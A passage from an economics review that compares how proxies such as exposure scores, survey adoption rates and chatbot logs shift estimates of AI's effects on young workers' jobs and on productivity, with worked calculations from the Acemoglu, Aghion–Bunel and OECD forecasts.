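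The choice of base year also makes the ADP result look larger. Both studies measure changes from 2019, but in the ADP data the AI estimate for 2018 is already −0.59 when the regression includes remote work, so junior hiring in exposed jobs was unusually high in 2019. Measured from 2018, the AI estimate for 2025 is still negative, but the fall is 0.93 points instead of 1.52.

Lambert and Schindler usually found a larger estimate for remote work than for AI, whichever AI proxy they used. They paired three AI measures (the Eloundou scores, the Felten language-model index and one based on Claude use) with two measures of remote work, and tested each pair on two outcomes and at two levels of detail. The remote-work estimate was larger in 21 of the 24 cases. They also looked at the share of job advertisements that asked for no more than three years' experience, and there the AI estimate changed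 sign once they added remote work to the regression.

The paper's best evidence comes from comparing firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms that had a similar mix of occupations but did not. This comparison doesn't use exposure. Junior hiring later fell by about 1 percentage point more at the firms that had advertised remote jobs. The paper doesn't include a comparable test of AI adoption because it lacked the data.

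They also offer the best evidence here on Canada. The junior share of new hires has fallen sharply since late 2022 in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia, and by 2025 it was roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level across the four countries. In each country, remote work predicted the fall after controls for AI exposure. AI exposure also remained significantly linked to lower junior hiring only in Britain, and in only one version of the regression. A purely American explanation is unlikely because the share fell in four countries with different interest rates and immigration rules. But AI and remote work both spread in all four, so the shared decline alone can't separate their effects.

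Estimates from the CPS fall between these two extremes. The survey records whether people worked from home, so Dominski and colleagues could control for actual remote work. When they controlled for the growth in remote work since 2023, the decline among the young was still nearly 8 percent. Controlling for the level of remote work as well reduced the estimate to between 4 and 5 percent and made it much less precise. Remote work could therefore explain nearly all, some or very little of the pattern, depending on the dataset.

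Even a regression that includes both remote work and AI exposure may not separate their effects. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article by the economist David Deming in the newsletter Forked Lightning, suggests that the pandemic broke junior office work into written tasks that a machine can read. If firms that went remote then found AI easier to use, some of the effect that a regression attributes to remote work would have come through AI. Henseke and colleagues found that exposure scores in Britain also predict the use of ordinary office software, so the scores may reflect other changes in office life besides remote work.

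### Replacing exposure with reported adoption

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard measured AI adoption with Danish surveys instead of occupation scores, and linked the surveys to official records of earnings and hours. They found little effect two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Lambert and Schindler. SIEPR reports that adoption did change which tasks workers did and how they spent their time.

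Humlum and Vestergaard's earlier result could mean only that Denmark differs from the United States, or that two years was too short. Their 2026 update is more informative because it applies two proxies in one country. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that they found the American age pattern in Denmark too, but that changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

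The choice of proxy explains this disagreement, and both results can be true. Suppose employment of young accountants falls by 10 percent both at firms that encourage chatbot use and at firms that don't, while employment of young carpenters stays the same. Comparing accountants with carpenters gives an effect of −10 percent, while comparing accountants at the two kinds of firm gives zero.

The Danish result is the strongest reason to doubt that AI caused the decline in young people's employment, but it isn't decisive. Encouragement is a loose measure of use, since many people use chatbots at work without it. Firms may also stop hiring juniors before they use AI because they expect it to do the work soon. And firms that adopt AI may take business from competitors that don't, which then cut jobs, as happened with robots in Spain. Other Nordic studies of official records, which Dominski and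 colleagues cite, found little effect on young workers.

Comparing adopters with other firms can also show a gain in jobs. SIEPR describes a study of firms' AI spending by Ramp's economists, which found that employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after a firm adopted AI, mainly at the firms that spent the most per employee. Growing firms buy more of most things, so this is weak evidence that AI creates jobs. Still, a researcher can find a negative, zero or positive link between AI and employment by using exposure, encouragement or spending, respectively, as the proxy. Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar difference between results based on AI advertisements and those based on AI exposure.

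Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't compare firms that had adopted AI with others because firms are anonymous in ADP's data, so they grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the most use, and fell least in the states with the least use. An effect of AI could produce this pattern, but states with many Claude users probably also have more technology firms and remote workers.

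### Findings that survive a change of proxy

The most robust finding is that AI has not caused a large fall in total employment. It holds for all five of Eckhardt and Goldschlag's exposure measures, for the rise in exposure that Dominski and colleagues use, and for adoption in Denmark. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Yale's Budget Lab also found little relationship between exposure and total employment in the CPS, and a follow-up study found the same after controlling for other differences between exposed occupations and the rest. These studies can't rule out a fall of one or two percent in exposed jobs.

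The decline in employment among young workers appears with several different exposure scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives, including three versions of the Felten index and a score based on Copilot conversations, and with each one, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell by 10 to 13 percent. When Dominski and colleagues replaced their own measure with the Eloundou scores or the Felten language-model index, the decline among workers under 30 grew slightly, to between 9 and 10 percent. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. The estimated size of the decline is more sensitive to the choice of proxy, since changing the AI rater or the chat log has altered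 coefficients considerably in other studies.

This agreement may not mean that AI caused the effects. One of the five alternative measures in the payroll study was the 2018 index of suitability for machine learning, which barely predicts who uses generative AI. If it gives much the same result as scores that predict use well, the result may reflect something else that a broad class of office and sales jobs have in common. Or AI may be replacing clerks and customer service staff who don't use it themselves, and surveys of users would miss them.

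A more specific proxy could help separate these explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude's logs to split AI use in each occupation into automation, where users hand over the task, and assistance, where Claude helps the worker. In a regression that included both measures and total use, each one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with a fall of about 10 percent in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds. Neither assistance nor total use was significantly associated with employment in this age group. Later logs gave a similar result for automation, a fall of about 8 percent.

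A drop in hiring mainly in jobs where people hand whole tasks to Claude is better evidence for an effect of AI than the overall gap, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously cause that pattern. But this evidence depends on how one company's software classifies its own users' conversations. It also compares occupations, and the jobs easiest to hand to a chatbot may be the ones firms were already moving abroad or replacing with older software.

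## How the choice of proxy changes productivity estimates and forecasts

Studies of AI and jobs pair a proxy with existing employment figures, but productivity forecasts can't yet be checked against outcomes. Economists usually make these forecasts by multiplying several proxies together, so an exposure share that is twice its true value doubles the forecast.

### The task-based formula

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. A bakery that buys a second oven may sell more bread per hour of work, which raises its labour productivity but not necessarily its TFP. If it sells more per hour because it schedules its existing oven better, both rise.

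Most forecasts of what AI will do to productivity use a method that the economists Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting". Bick and colleagues write it as

productivity gain = sum over tasks of (ω × a × g)

where ω (omega) is the task's share of the economy, a is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive AI makes them at it. Suppose report writing is 5 percent of all work, 40 percent of the people who write reports use AI for them, and AI makes those people 30 percent more productive. Report writing then adds 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent, to productivity. The forecast is the total for all tasks.

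The method relies on Hulten's theorem, which works like a calculation for a household budget. If rent is 30 percent of spending and falls by 10 percent, the cost of living falls by 3 percent. The calculation is accurate only for small changes, because people change what they buy after a large one.

Economists rarely know the adoption rate a and the gain g for every task, so they often multiply the averages instead. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks. For one, 60 percent of workers use AI and gain 40 percent. For the other, 10 percent use it and gain 10 percent. The total gain is 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.4) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 12.5 percent, but multiplying the average adoption rate (35 percent) by the average gain (25 percent) gives only 8.75 percent. Multiplying averages therefore understates the total if people use AI most where it helps most, as one would expect them to.

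### Acemoglu's four inputs

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2024. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out the calculation as a product of four numbers:

TFP gain over ten years = exposed share of GDP × share of exposed tasks where AI pays × labour cost saving × labour share

= 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007.

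That is 0.7 percent over a decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

The first number, 19.9 percent, is a proxy for exposure and comes from the Eloundou scores. Uncertainty about δ, the weight given to tasks that need extra software, therefore makes this number uncertain too.

The second, 23 percent, is a distant proxy for adoption. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, by Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated that at current costs, American firms would save money by using AI for only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. A firm that wants a camera to spot faulty parts may have to pay for a custom system, while a firm that wants help with letters can buy a chatbot subscription. Aghion and Bunel also object that using the figure for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get any cheaper.

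The third number, 27 percent, is a proxy for the gain per user across the whole economy. It is the average of the gains found in two studies, one of professional writing (40 percent) and one of customer service (14 percent). Acemoglu left out a third study, which found a 56 percent gain for programmers, because he considered the programming task too narrowly defined. He also argues that 27 percent may be too optimistic for future uses, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

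The last number, 0.57, is labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure. The formula includes it because Acemoglu assumes that AI saves labour but not equipment or office space. Of the four numbers, it is closest to something statisticians measure, although the exposure adjustment also relies on a proxy.

The first and third inputs don't fit together well. The Eloundou rubric calls a task exposed only if AI could halve the time it takes, yet the formula uses a saving of 27 percent for exposed tasks. Using 50 percent instead would raise the ten-year gain from 0.7 to 1.3 percent. The 27 percent figure may well be closer to the truth, since Eloundou and colleagues guessed that real savings would be smaller than their raters estimated. But if raters overestimate how much time AI saves, they have probably labelled too many tasks as exposed, and the first input should be lower too.

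### Larger numbers from nearly the same formula

Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula and the labour share but chose different evidence for the other three inputs. Their main estimate is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068,

which is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. This is almost ten times Acemoglu's figure.

They raised the saving from 27 to 40 percent by including the study of programmers and using a later, higher result from the customer service study, in which workers' productivity settled about 25 percent above its starting level. They raised the share of tasks where AI pays from 23 to 50 percent by assuming that computing costs will keep falling by 22 percent a year. If costs fell by half each year, the share would reach about 80 percent. Both changes are reasonable for a ten-year forecast, although the second still relies on the costs of computer vision.

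The change in exposure matters most and is the hardest to defend. The 60 percent comes from an International Monetary Fund study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that builds on the Felten index. That index has no natural unit, so the researchers classed occupations that scored above the median as highly exposed. Their 60 percent is the share of workers in those occupations. Aghion and Bunel use it as the share of tasks that AI could affect, which is a different quantity because even an accountant in a highly exposed occupation has some tasks that AI can't help with.

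With the lowest value Aghion and Bunel consider plausible for each input, the formula gives 0.07 points a year, and with the highest it gives 1.24. They treat this range as a sign of how uncertain the subject is. As a cross-check, they skip the proxies and assume that AI will do what earlier technologies did. A boost like the one from electricity in Europe in the 1920s would add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, and one like the American computer boom would add 0.8. This method avoids errors in exposure scores, but it assumes an answer to the main question of whether AI resembles electricity.

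In *Miracle or Myth?*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) forecast that AI would add between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth. They estimate the gain in each industry by multiplying the gain per user by the industry's exposure to AI and by the share of firms that adopt it. Slides with the same title (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) list the inputs, which appear here beside the others.

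| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | OECD, low adoption | OECD, high adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 19.9% of GDP | 60% | Eloundou, 2023 models | Eloundou, with added software |
| Adoption | 23% of exposed tasks | 50% of exposed tasks | 23% of firms | 40% of firms |
| Gain per use | 27% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Labour share | 0.57 | 0.57 | Not used | Not used |
| TFP gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

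The OECD's low scenario is more than three times Acemoglu's estimate, even though both use a 23 percent adoption rate and the Eloundou scores. One reason is that the OECD team doesn't multiply by the labour share. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* that a worker who finishes sooner also frees a computer and a desk, so AI saves capital as well as labour. Applying that reasoning to Acemoglu's calculation would raise the ten-year gain from 0.7 to 1.2 percent. The rest of the difference comes from higher exposure, a slightly higher gain per use, and links between industries, through which cheaper legal or financial services lower costs for the firms that buy them.

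The 23 percent figure also means different things in the two studies. Acemoglu uses it as the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to do with AI, while the OECD team uses it as the share of firms that use AI and assumes that those firms use it for every exposed task.

The estimated gains differ widely by industry. In the most exposed services, such as finance, AI with added software could help with about 80 percent of tasks. At 40 percent adoption, productivity would rise by 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 9.6 percent over ten years. In an industry where AI could help with 10 percent of tasks and adoption was 23 percent, the gain would be 0.7 percent.

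Such uneven gains can limit the total gain. As an industry becomes more productive, its prices tend to fall, and people may spend a smaller share of their income on its products, so further gains in that industry add less to overall productivity. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease. The OECD slides give the example of American computer and electronics manufacturing, where TFP rose by about 800 percent between 1995 and 2007 while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent. The OECD team uses a model of the whole economy to estimate how much this effect might reduce the gains from AI. The reduction is largest if customers want little more of what AI makes cheaper and workers can't easily change industries.

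Later OECD estimates are harder to compare because they forecast different outcomes. The 2025 study of the G7 countries forecasts labour productivity, which usually rises more than TFP because firms respond to better technology by investing. It estimates gains of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan, where finance and other exposed services make up less of the economy and fewer firms use AI. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, forecast income per person in the OECD and G20 countries and find gains of 0.1 to 0.95 points a year. Income can rise even in a country that doesn't use AI, if its imports get cheaper. It can also suffer if the country exports services that AI makes cheaper and its own firms are slow to adopt AI.

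According to Haskel and Corrado, Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points of TFP growth corresponds to 0.12 points of labour productivity growth, and the top of the published range is 3.5. Comparing a TFP forecast with a labour productivity forecast will therefore make their disagreement look larger or smaller than it is.

### Changing one input at a time

Replacing Acemoglu's inputs one by one with those of Aghion and Bunel shows how much each contributes to the gap.

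| Change to Acemoglu's calculation | TFP gain over ten years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70% | 0.07 |
| Exposure of 60% instead of 19.9% | 2.12% | 0.21 |
| AI pays for 50% of exposed tasks instead of 23% | 1.53% | 0.15 |
| Saving of 40% instead of 27% | 1.04% | 0.10 |
| All three | 6.84% | 0.68 |

Changing only the exposure measure triples the estimate and accounts for about half of the gap on a multiplicative scale. The share of tasks where using AI is profitable accounts for another third. Evidence on how much AI helps its users, which gets most public attention, accounts for less than a fifth.

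Exposure estimates would be uncertain even if everyone used the Eloundou rubric. Mouchel and colleagues calculated versions with average task scores from 0.26 to 0.47. With Acemoglu's other inputs, that range gives ten-year productivity gains of 0.9 to 1.7 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the averages aren't weighted by each task's share of GDP, but they show that the choice of rater can nearly double the forecast.

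The adoption input is just as easy to replace. Surveys from late 2025 and 2026 report three widely quoted adoption rates, and a forecaster could be tempted to use any of them instead of Acemoglu's 23 percent.

| Rate | What it counts | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms that use AI | 0.55% |
| 45% | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 1.38% |
| 78% | Workers whose employer uses AI | 2.39% |

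The largest result is more than four times the smallest. None of them is right, because the formula requires the share of exposed work that people do with AI, while these rates count firms, workers, or workers at adopting firms.

Different proxies can give different adoption rates for the same economy. Suppose ten firms employ 1,000 workers, with 820 at one firm and 20 at each of the other nine. The large firm and one small firm use AI, so 20 percent of firms are adopters, and 84 percent of workers have an employer that uses AI. Only 400 workers, or 40 percent, use AI themselves, each for a quarter of the work it could help with. If all workers have the same amount of work that AI could help with, they use AI for 10 percent of that work overall.

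The right number for the formula is 10 percent, lower than all three survey rates. A forecaster who used 84 percent would overstate the gain more than eightfold. The rate for firms comes closest only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If the eight small firms without AI merged into one, the rate for firms would rise from 20 to 67 percent without anyone changing how they work.

Task-level surveys come closer to measuring the formula's inputs. Bick and colleagues publish the distribution of adoption rates across tasks in the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS). Using the midpoint of each band in their chart, the average adoption rate is about 20 percent, less than half the share of workers who use generative AI. This average already includes tasks that AI can't help with, so it should replace the product of Acemoglu's first two inputs, which is 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of tasks.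 Workers therefore already report using AI regularly for about four times the share of work that Acemoglu's calculation assumes over a decade.

This doesn't mean Acemoglu's estimate is four times too low, because someone who regularly uses AI for reports may use it only to polish the final paragraph, while the formula applies the saving to the whole task. The survey also counts tasks without measuring how long each takes.

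### How a survey question can change a ten-year forecast

In its 2025 study, the OECD team bases its adoption rates for 2034 on how earlier technologies spread. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then faster, then slow again as the last firms join. The team models slow adoption on electricity, medium adoption on computers and the internet, and fast adoption on mobile phones. It expects between 30 and 60 percent of firms in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany to use AI regularly in their core business by 2034.

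A forecast of this kind is sensitive to the starting adoption rate. On a simple S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the odds of adoption (adopters divided by non-adopters) grow at a constant rate. If adoption rises from 10 to 40 percent in ten years, the odds increase sixfold, from 10/90 to 40/60. If adoption starts at 17 percent instead, the same sixfold increase takes the odds from 17/83 to about 1.23, so 55 percent of firms use AI after ten years.

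Those two starting points are the adoption rates from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) just before and after the Census Bureau reworded its question in November 2025. On this curve, the new wording would raise the ten-year adoption forecast from 40 to 55 percent and the forecast productivity gain by more than a third, even if no firm changed its behaviour.

The rewording also makes it hard to tell whether adoption is following the OECD's 2024 forecast. The forecast's low scenario assumed that 23 percent of firms would use AI after ten years. The BTOS rate was already 24.6 percent by October 2026, about eight years before the end of that period. But the forecast started from the old question, which asked about AI used in producing goods and services. It is also meant to track regular use in core business functions, while a firm that uses a chatbot for occasional emails can answer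 yes to the new question. Part of the rise is real, but the survey can't show how much of it counts towards the forecast.

### Estimates from saved time and chat logs

Researchers can also ask workers how much time AI saves them instead of using exposure. In the RPS for May 2026, the answers implied savings of 2.2 percent of all working hours. If workers spent all of that time on equally valuable work, labour productivity would be about 2.2 percent higher than without AI. That gain would already exceed the 1.2 percent that Acemoglu's estimate implies for a whole decade.

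When workers estimate how much time AI saves them, they may forget the time a colleague spends correcting the AI-assisted work. They may also spend some of the saved time on work that is worth less than the work AI sped up.

If workers use AI for about 20 percent of their tasks, the survey's 2.2 percent time saving implies an average saving of about 11 percent of the time those tasks would take. This is far below the 27 to 40 percent in the forecasts. One explanation is that researchers chose tasks that suit AI for their experiments. Another is that workers in an experiment use the tool throughout, while workers in a normal week use it for parts of a task. Either way, combining survey adoption rates with gains from experiments would probably overstate what AI has done so far.

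Saved time may also take years to show up in a firm's output. Goldschlag cites an analysis of US manufacturers by McElheran and colleagues, which found that labour productivity fell after firms adopted AI, then recovered and grew. Firms may have to retrain people and reorganise production before they benefit. The formula has no term for this adjustment, so it can be right about the eventual gain but wrong about the first few years. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, however, predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or close to half a point a year.

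Chat logs can supply the gain per use instead of the survey. Bick and colleagues show that if every use of AI takes the same number of chats, the formula becomes

productivity gain = A × sum over tasks of (c × g)

where A is the share of all work that people do with AI and c is the task's share of chats. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), two researchers at Anthropic, estimated g from the content of conversations with Claude. Anthropic's estimates from this kind of data range from 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, depending on the assumptions.

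Researchers can't calculate A from the logs, because the logs contain no information about people who don't use the product. Bick and colleagues point out that Tamkin and McCrory assumed everyone would use AI for the tasks that suit it. This assumption has a large effect on the estimate. With an average gain of 30 percent, the formula gives 6 percent if people do a fifth of all work with AI and 15 percent if they do half. The results therefore describe what AI could add if everyone used it, and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

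Chat logs can also distort the average productivity gain when some tasks take more chats than others. In the earlier example of report writing and debugging, 83 percent of the AI-assisted work was report writing, but 75 percent of the chats were about debugging, because each bug took 15 chats. Suppose AI raises productivity by 20 percent for reports and 50 percent for debugging. The average gain is 25 percent when weighted by work but 42.5 percent when weighted by chats, so using the logs would overstate the gain by 70 percent even if the researchers had measured g perfectly for both tasks.

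### What the proxies miss as AI improves

All of these estimates describe AI systems that existed when the data was collected. The OECD still uses the Eloundou scores, which date from 2023, for forecasts that run to 2034. Its "expanded" scenario adds software to the 2023 models but doesn't replace them with better ones. Lund and colleagues report that the best models now score about 26 percent higher than GPT-4 on an index of benchmark results from the research group Epoch AI. They argue that even updated exposure scores would be "signals, not forecasts".

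Nobody can convert that 26 percent rise into exposure, because the index has no unit that corresponds to tasks or hours. The rise could mean that AI can help with slightly more work or with several times as much. Benchmarks can also miss differences that matter at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of the standard Epoch expects of its staff, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

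Adoption rates have a different limit, which is that they can't exceed 100 percent. The surveyed time savings are the product of three numbers:

45.2% of workers use AI × 14% of their working time × 21 minutes saved per hour of use = 2.2% of all hours.

If every worker adopted AI and nothing else changed, the savings would rise to 4.9 percent, a little more than double their current level. Use per adopter has much more room to grow. If all workers spent 28 percent of their time using AI and saved an hour for each hour of use, savings would reach 28 percent. A study that tracks only the share of workers who use AI would record a rise from 45 to 100 percent and miss most of the increase in savings.

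A more basic problem is that counts of human users miss the work AI systems do alone. Suppose ten clerks process invoices and five of them use a chatbot. The company then installs an AI agent that processes half of the invoices overnight, and moves four clerks to other work, two of whom used the chatbot. Three of the remaining six use a chatbot, so the adoption rate is still 50 percent. In the formula, a is the share of workers who use AI for a task, so it doesn't count invoices that no worker touches. Researchers would need to measure the share of output that AI produces, with or without a person, perhaps from firms' records or from traffic between firms' software and AI models.

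The list of tasks also stays fixed as work changes. Goldschlag reports that 11 percent of US firms using AI said it had created new tasks, about the same as the 10 percent that used it to replace existing ones. The formula can include savings on the old tasks but not the value of the new ones. Lund and colleagues point out that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, who prepare the material that AI systems learn from. As a result, an occupation that exists because of AI has no exposure score.

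Bick and colleagues let all three terms in the formula change over time. Workers who learn to use AI for one task may use it for others. Employers may remove barriers, for example by buying a version that keeps patients' records private. Better models raise g for existing users and attract new ones, and tasks can grow or shrink as a share of all work. This list of possible changes is useful, but it isn't a forecast, because none of the proxies shows how fast they will happen.

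### AI that speeds up research

The formula also leaves out most of the value of faster research. Suppose research makes up 3 percent of the economy and AI makes researchers 50 percent more productive. The formula gives a one-time gain of 1.5 percent. It doesn't include the better drugs, materials or machines that the extra research produces, which could raise productivity in every other industry for decades.

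Aghion and Bunel distinguish between a temporary rise in growth while firms adopt AI to produce goods and services, and a permanent rise if AI makes new ideas easier to find. They exclude the second effect, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound. They also say this effect might be slow because, for example, somebody has to make and test the millions of new materials an AI system can suggest.

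The effect could be largest in AI research, because better AI could speed up further improvements to AI. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

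This is direct evidence of an effect that no task-based forecast includes. But it comes from one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. It also covers tasks with clear instructions and measurable results, and faster progress on those tasks doesn't imply equally fast growth in the output of hospitals or building firms.

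### Slow adoption and fast-improving models

Economists who expect modest effects have good evidence about the present. No task in the RPS has an adoption rate above 70 percent, and the hours users spend with AI have barely changed. Many of the obstacles, such as privacy rules and legal liability, have little to do with the models' capabilities. Electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity much, because factories first had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines and rearrange the floor. Epoch's tests also support this view. None of the six models met its standard on any task, and the models often relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. A firm that gets such work from an AI system still has to pay someone to check and finish it.

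Economists who expect larger effects can accept all of this but reply that it describes weaker models. Whether people used AI in 2024 or 2025 depended on what it could do for them then. If models now improve twice as fast, a curve fitted to past adoption will be out of date sooner than one fitted to electricity or mobile phones. Large economic effects might also appear with little warning, because adoption can jump once AI is useful enough to justify the effort of learning to use it and checking its output.

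Bick and colleagues use an adoption rule under which people use AI if the gain exceeds their costs. Under this rule, both sides could be right about different jobs. Suppose AI could save each of 100 analysts two hours a week. For 20 of them, learning the tool and checking its work takes less than two hours a week, so they adopt it and save a total of 40 hours a week before costs. For another 60, it takes between two and four hours. If a better model saves each analyst four hours, all 80 adopt it and save 320 hours before costs. Doubling the time saved per analyst multiplies the total savings by eight, and a forecast based on the first 20 adopters would have missed most of the increase.

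Now suppose the other 80 analysts don't use AI because their employer forbids them to put clients' data into it. Until the employer changes the rule, doubling the gain raises the savings only from 40 to 80 hours. Both offices would have had the same exposure score and adoption rate before the better model arrived, so a forecaster could not have told from either proxy which outcome to expect.
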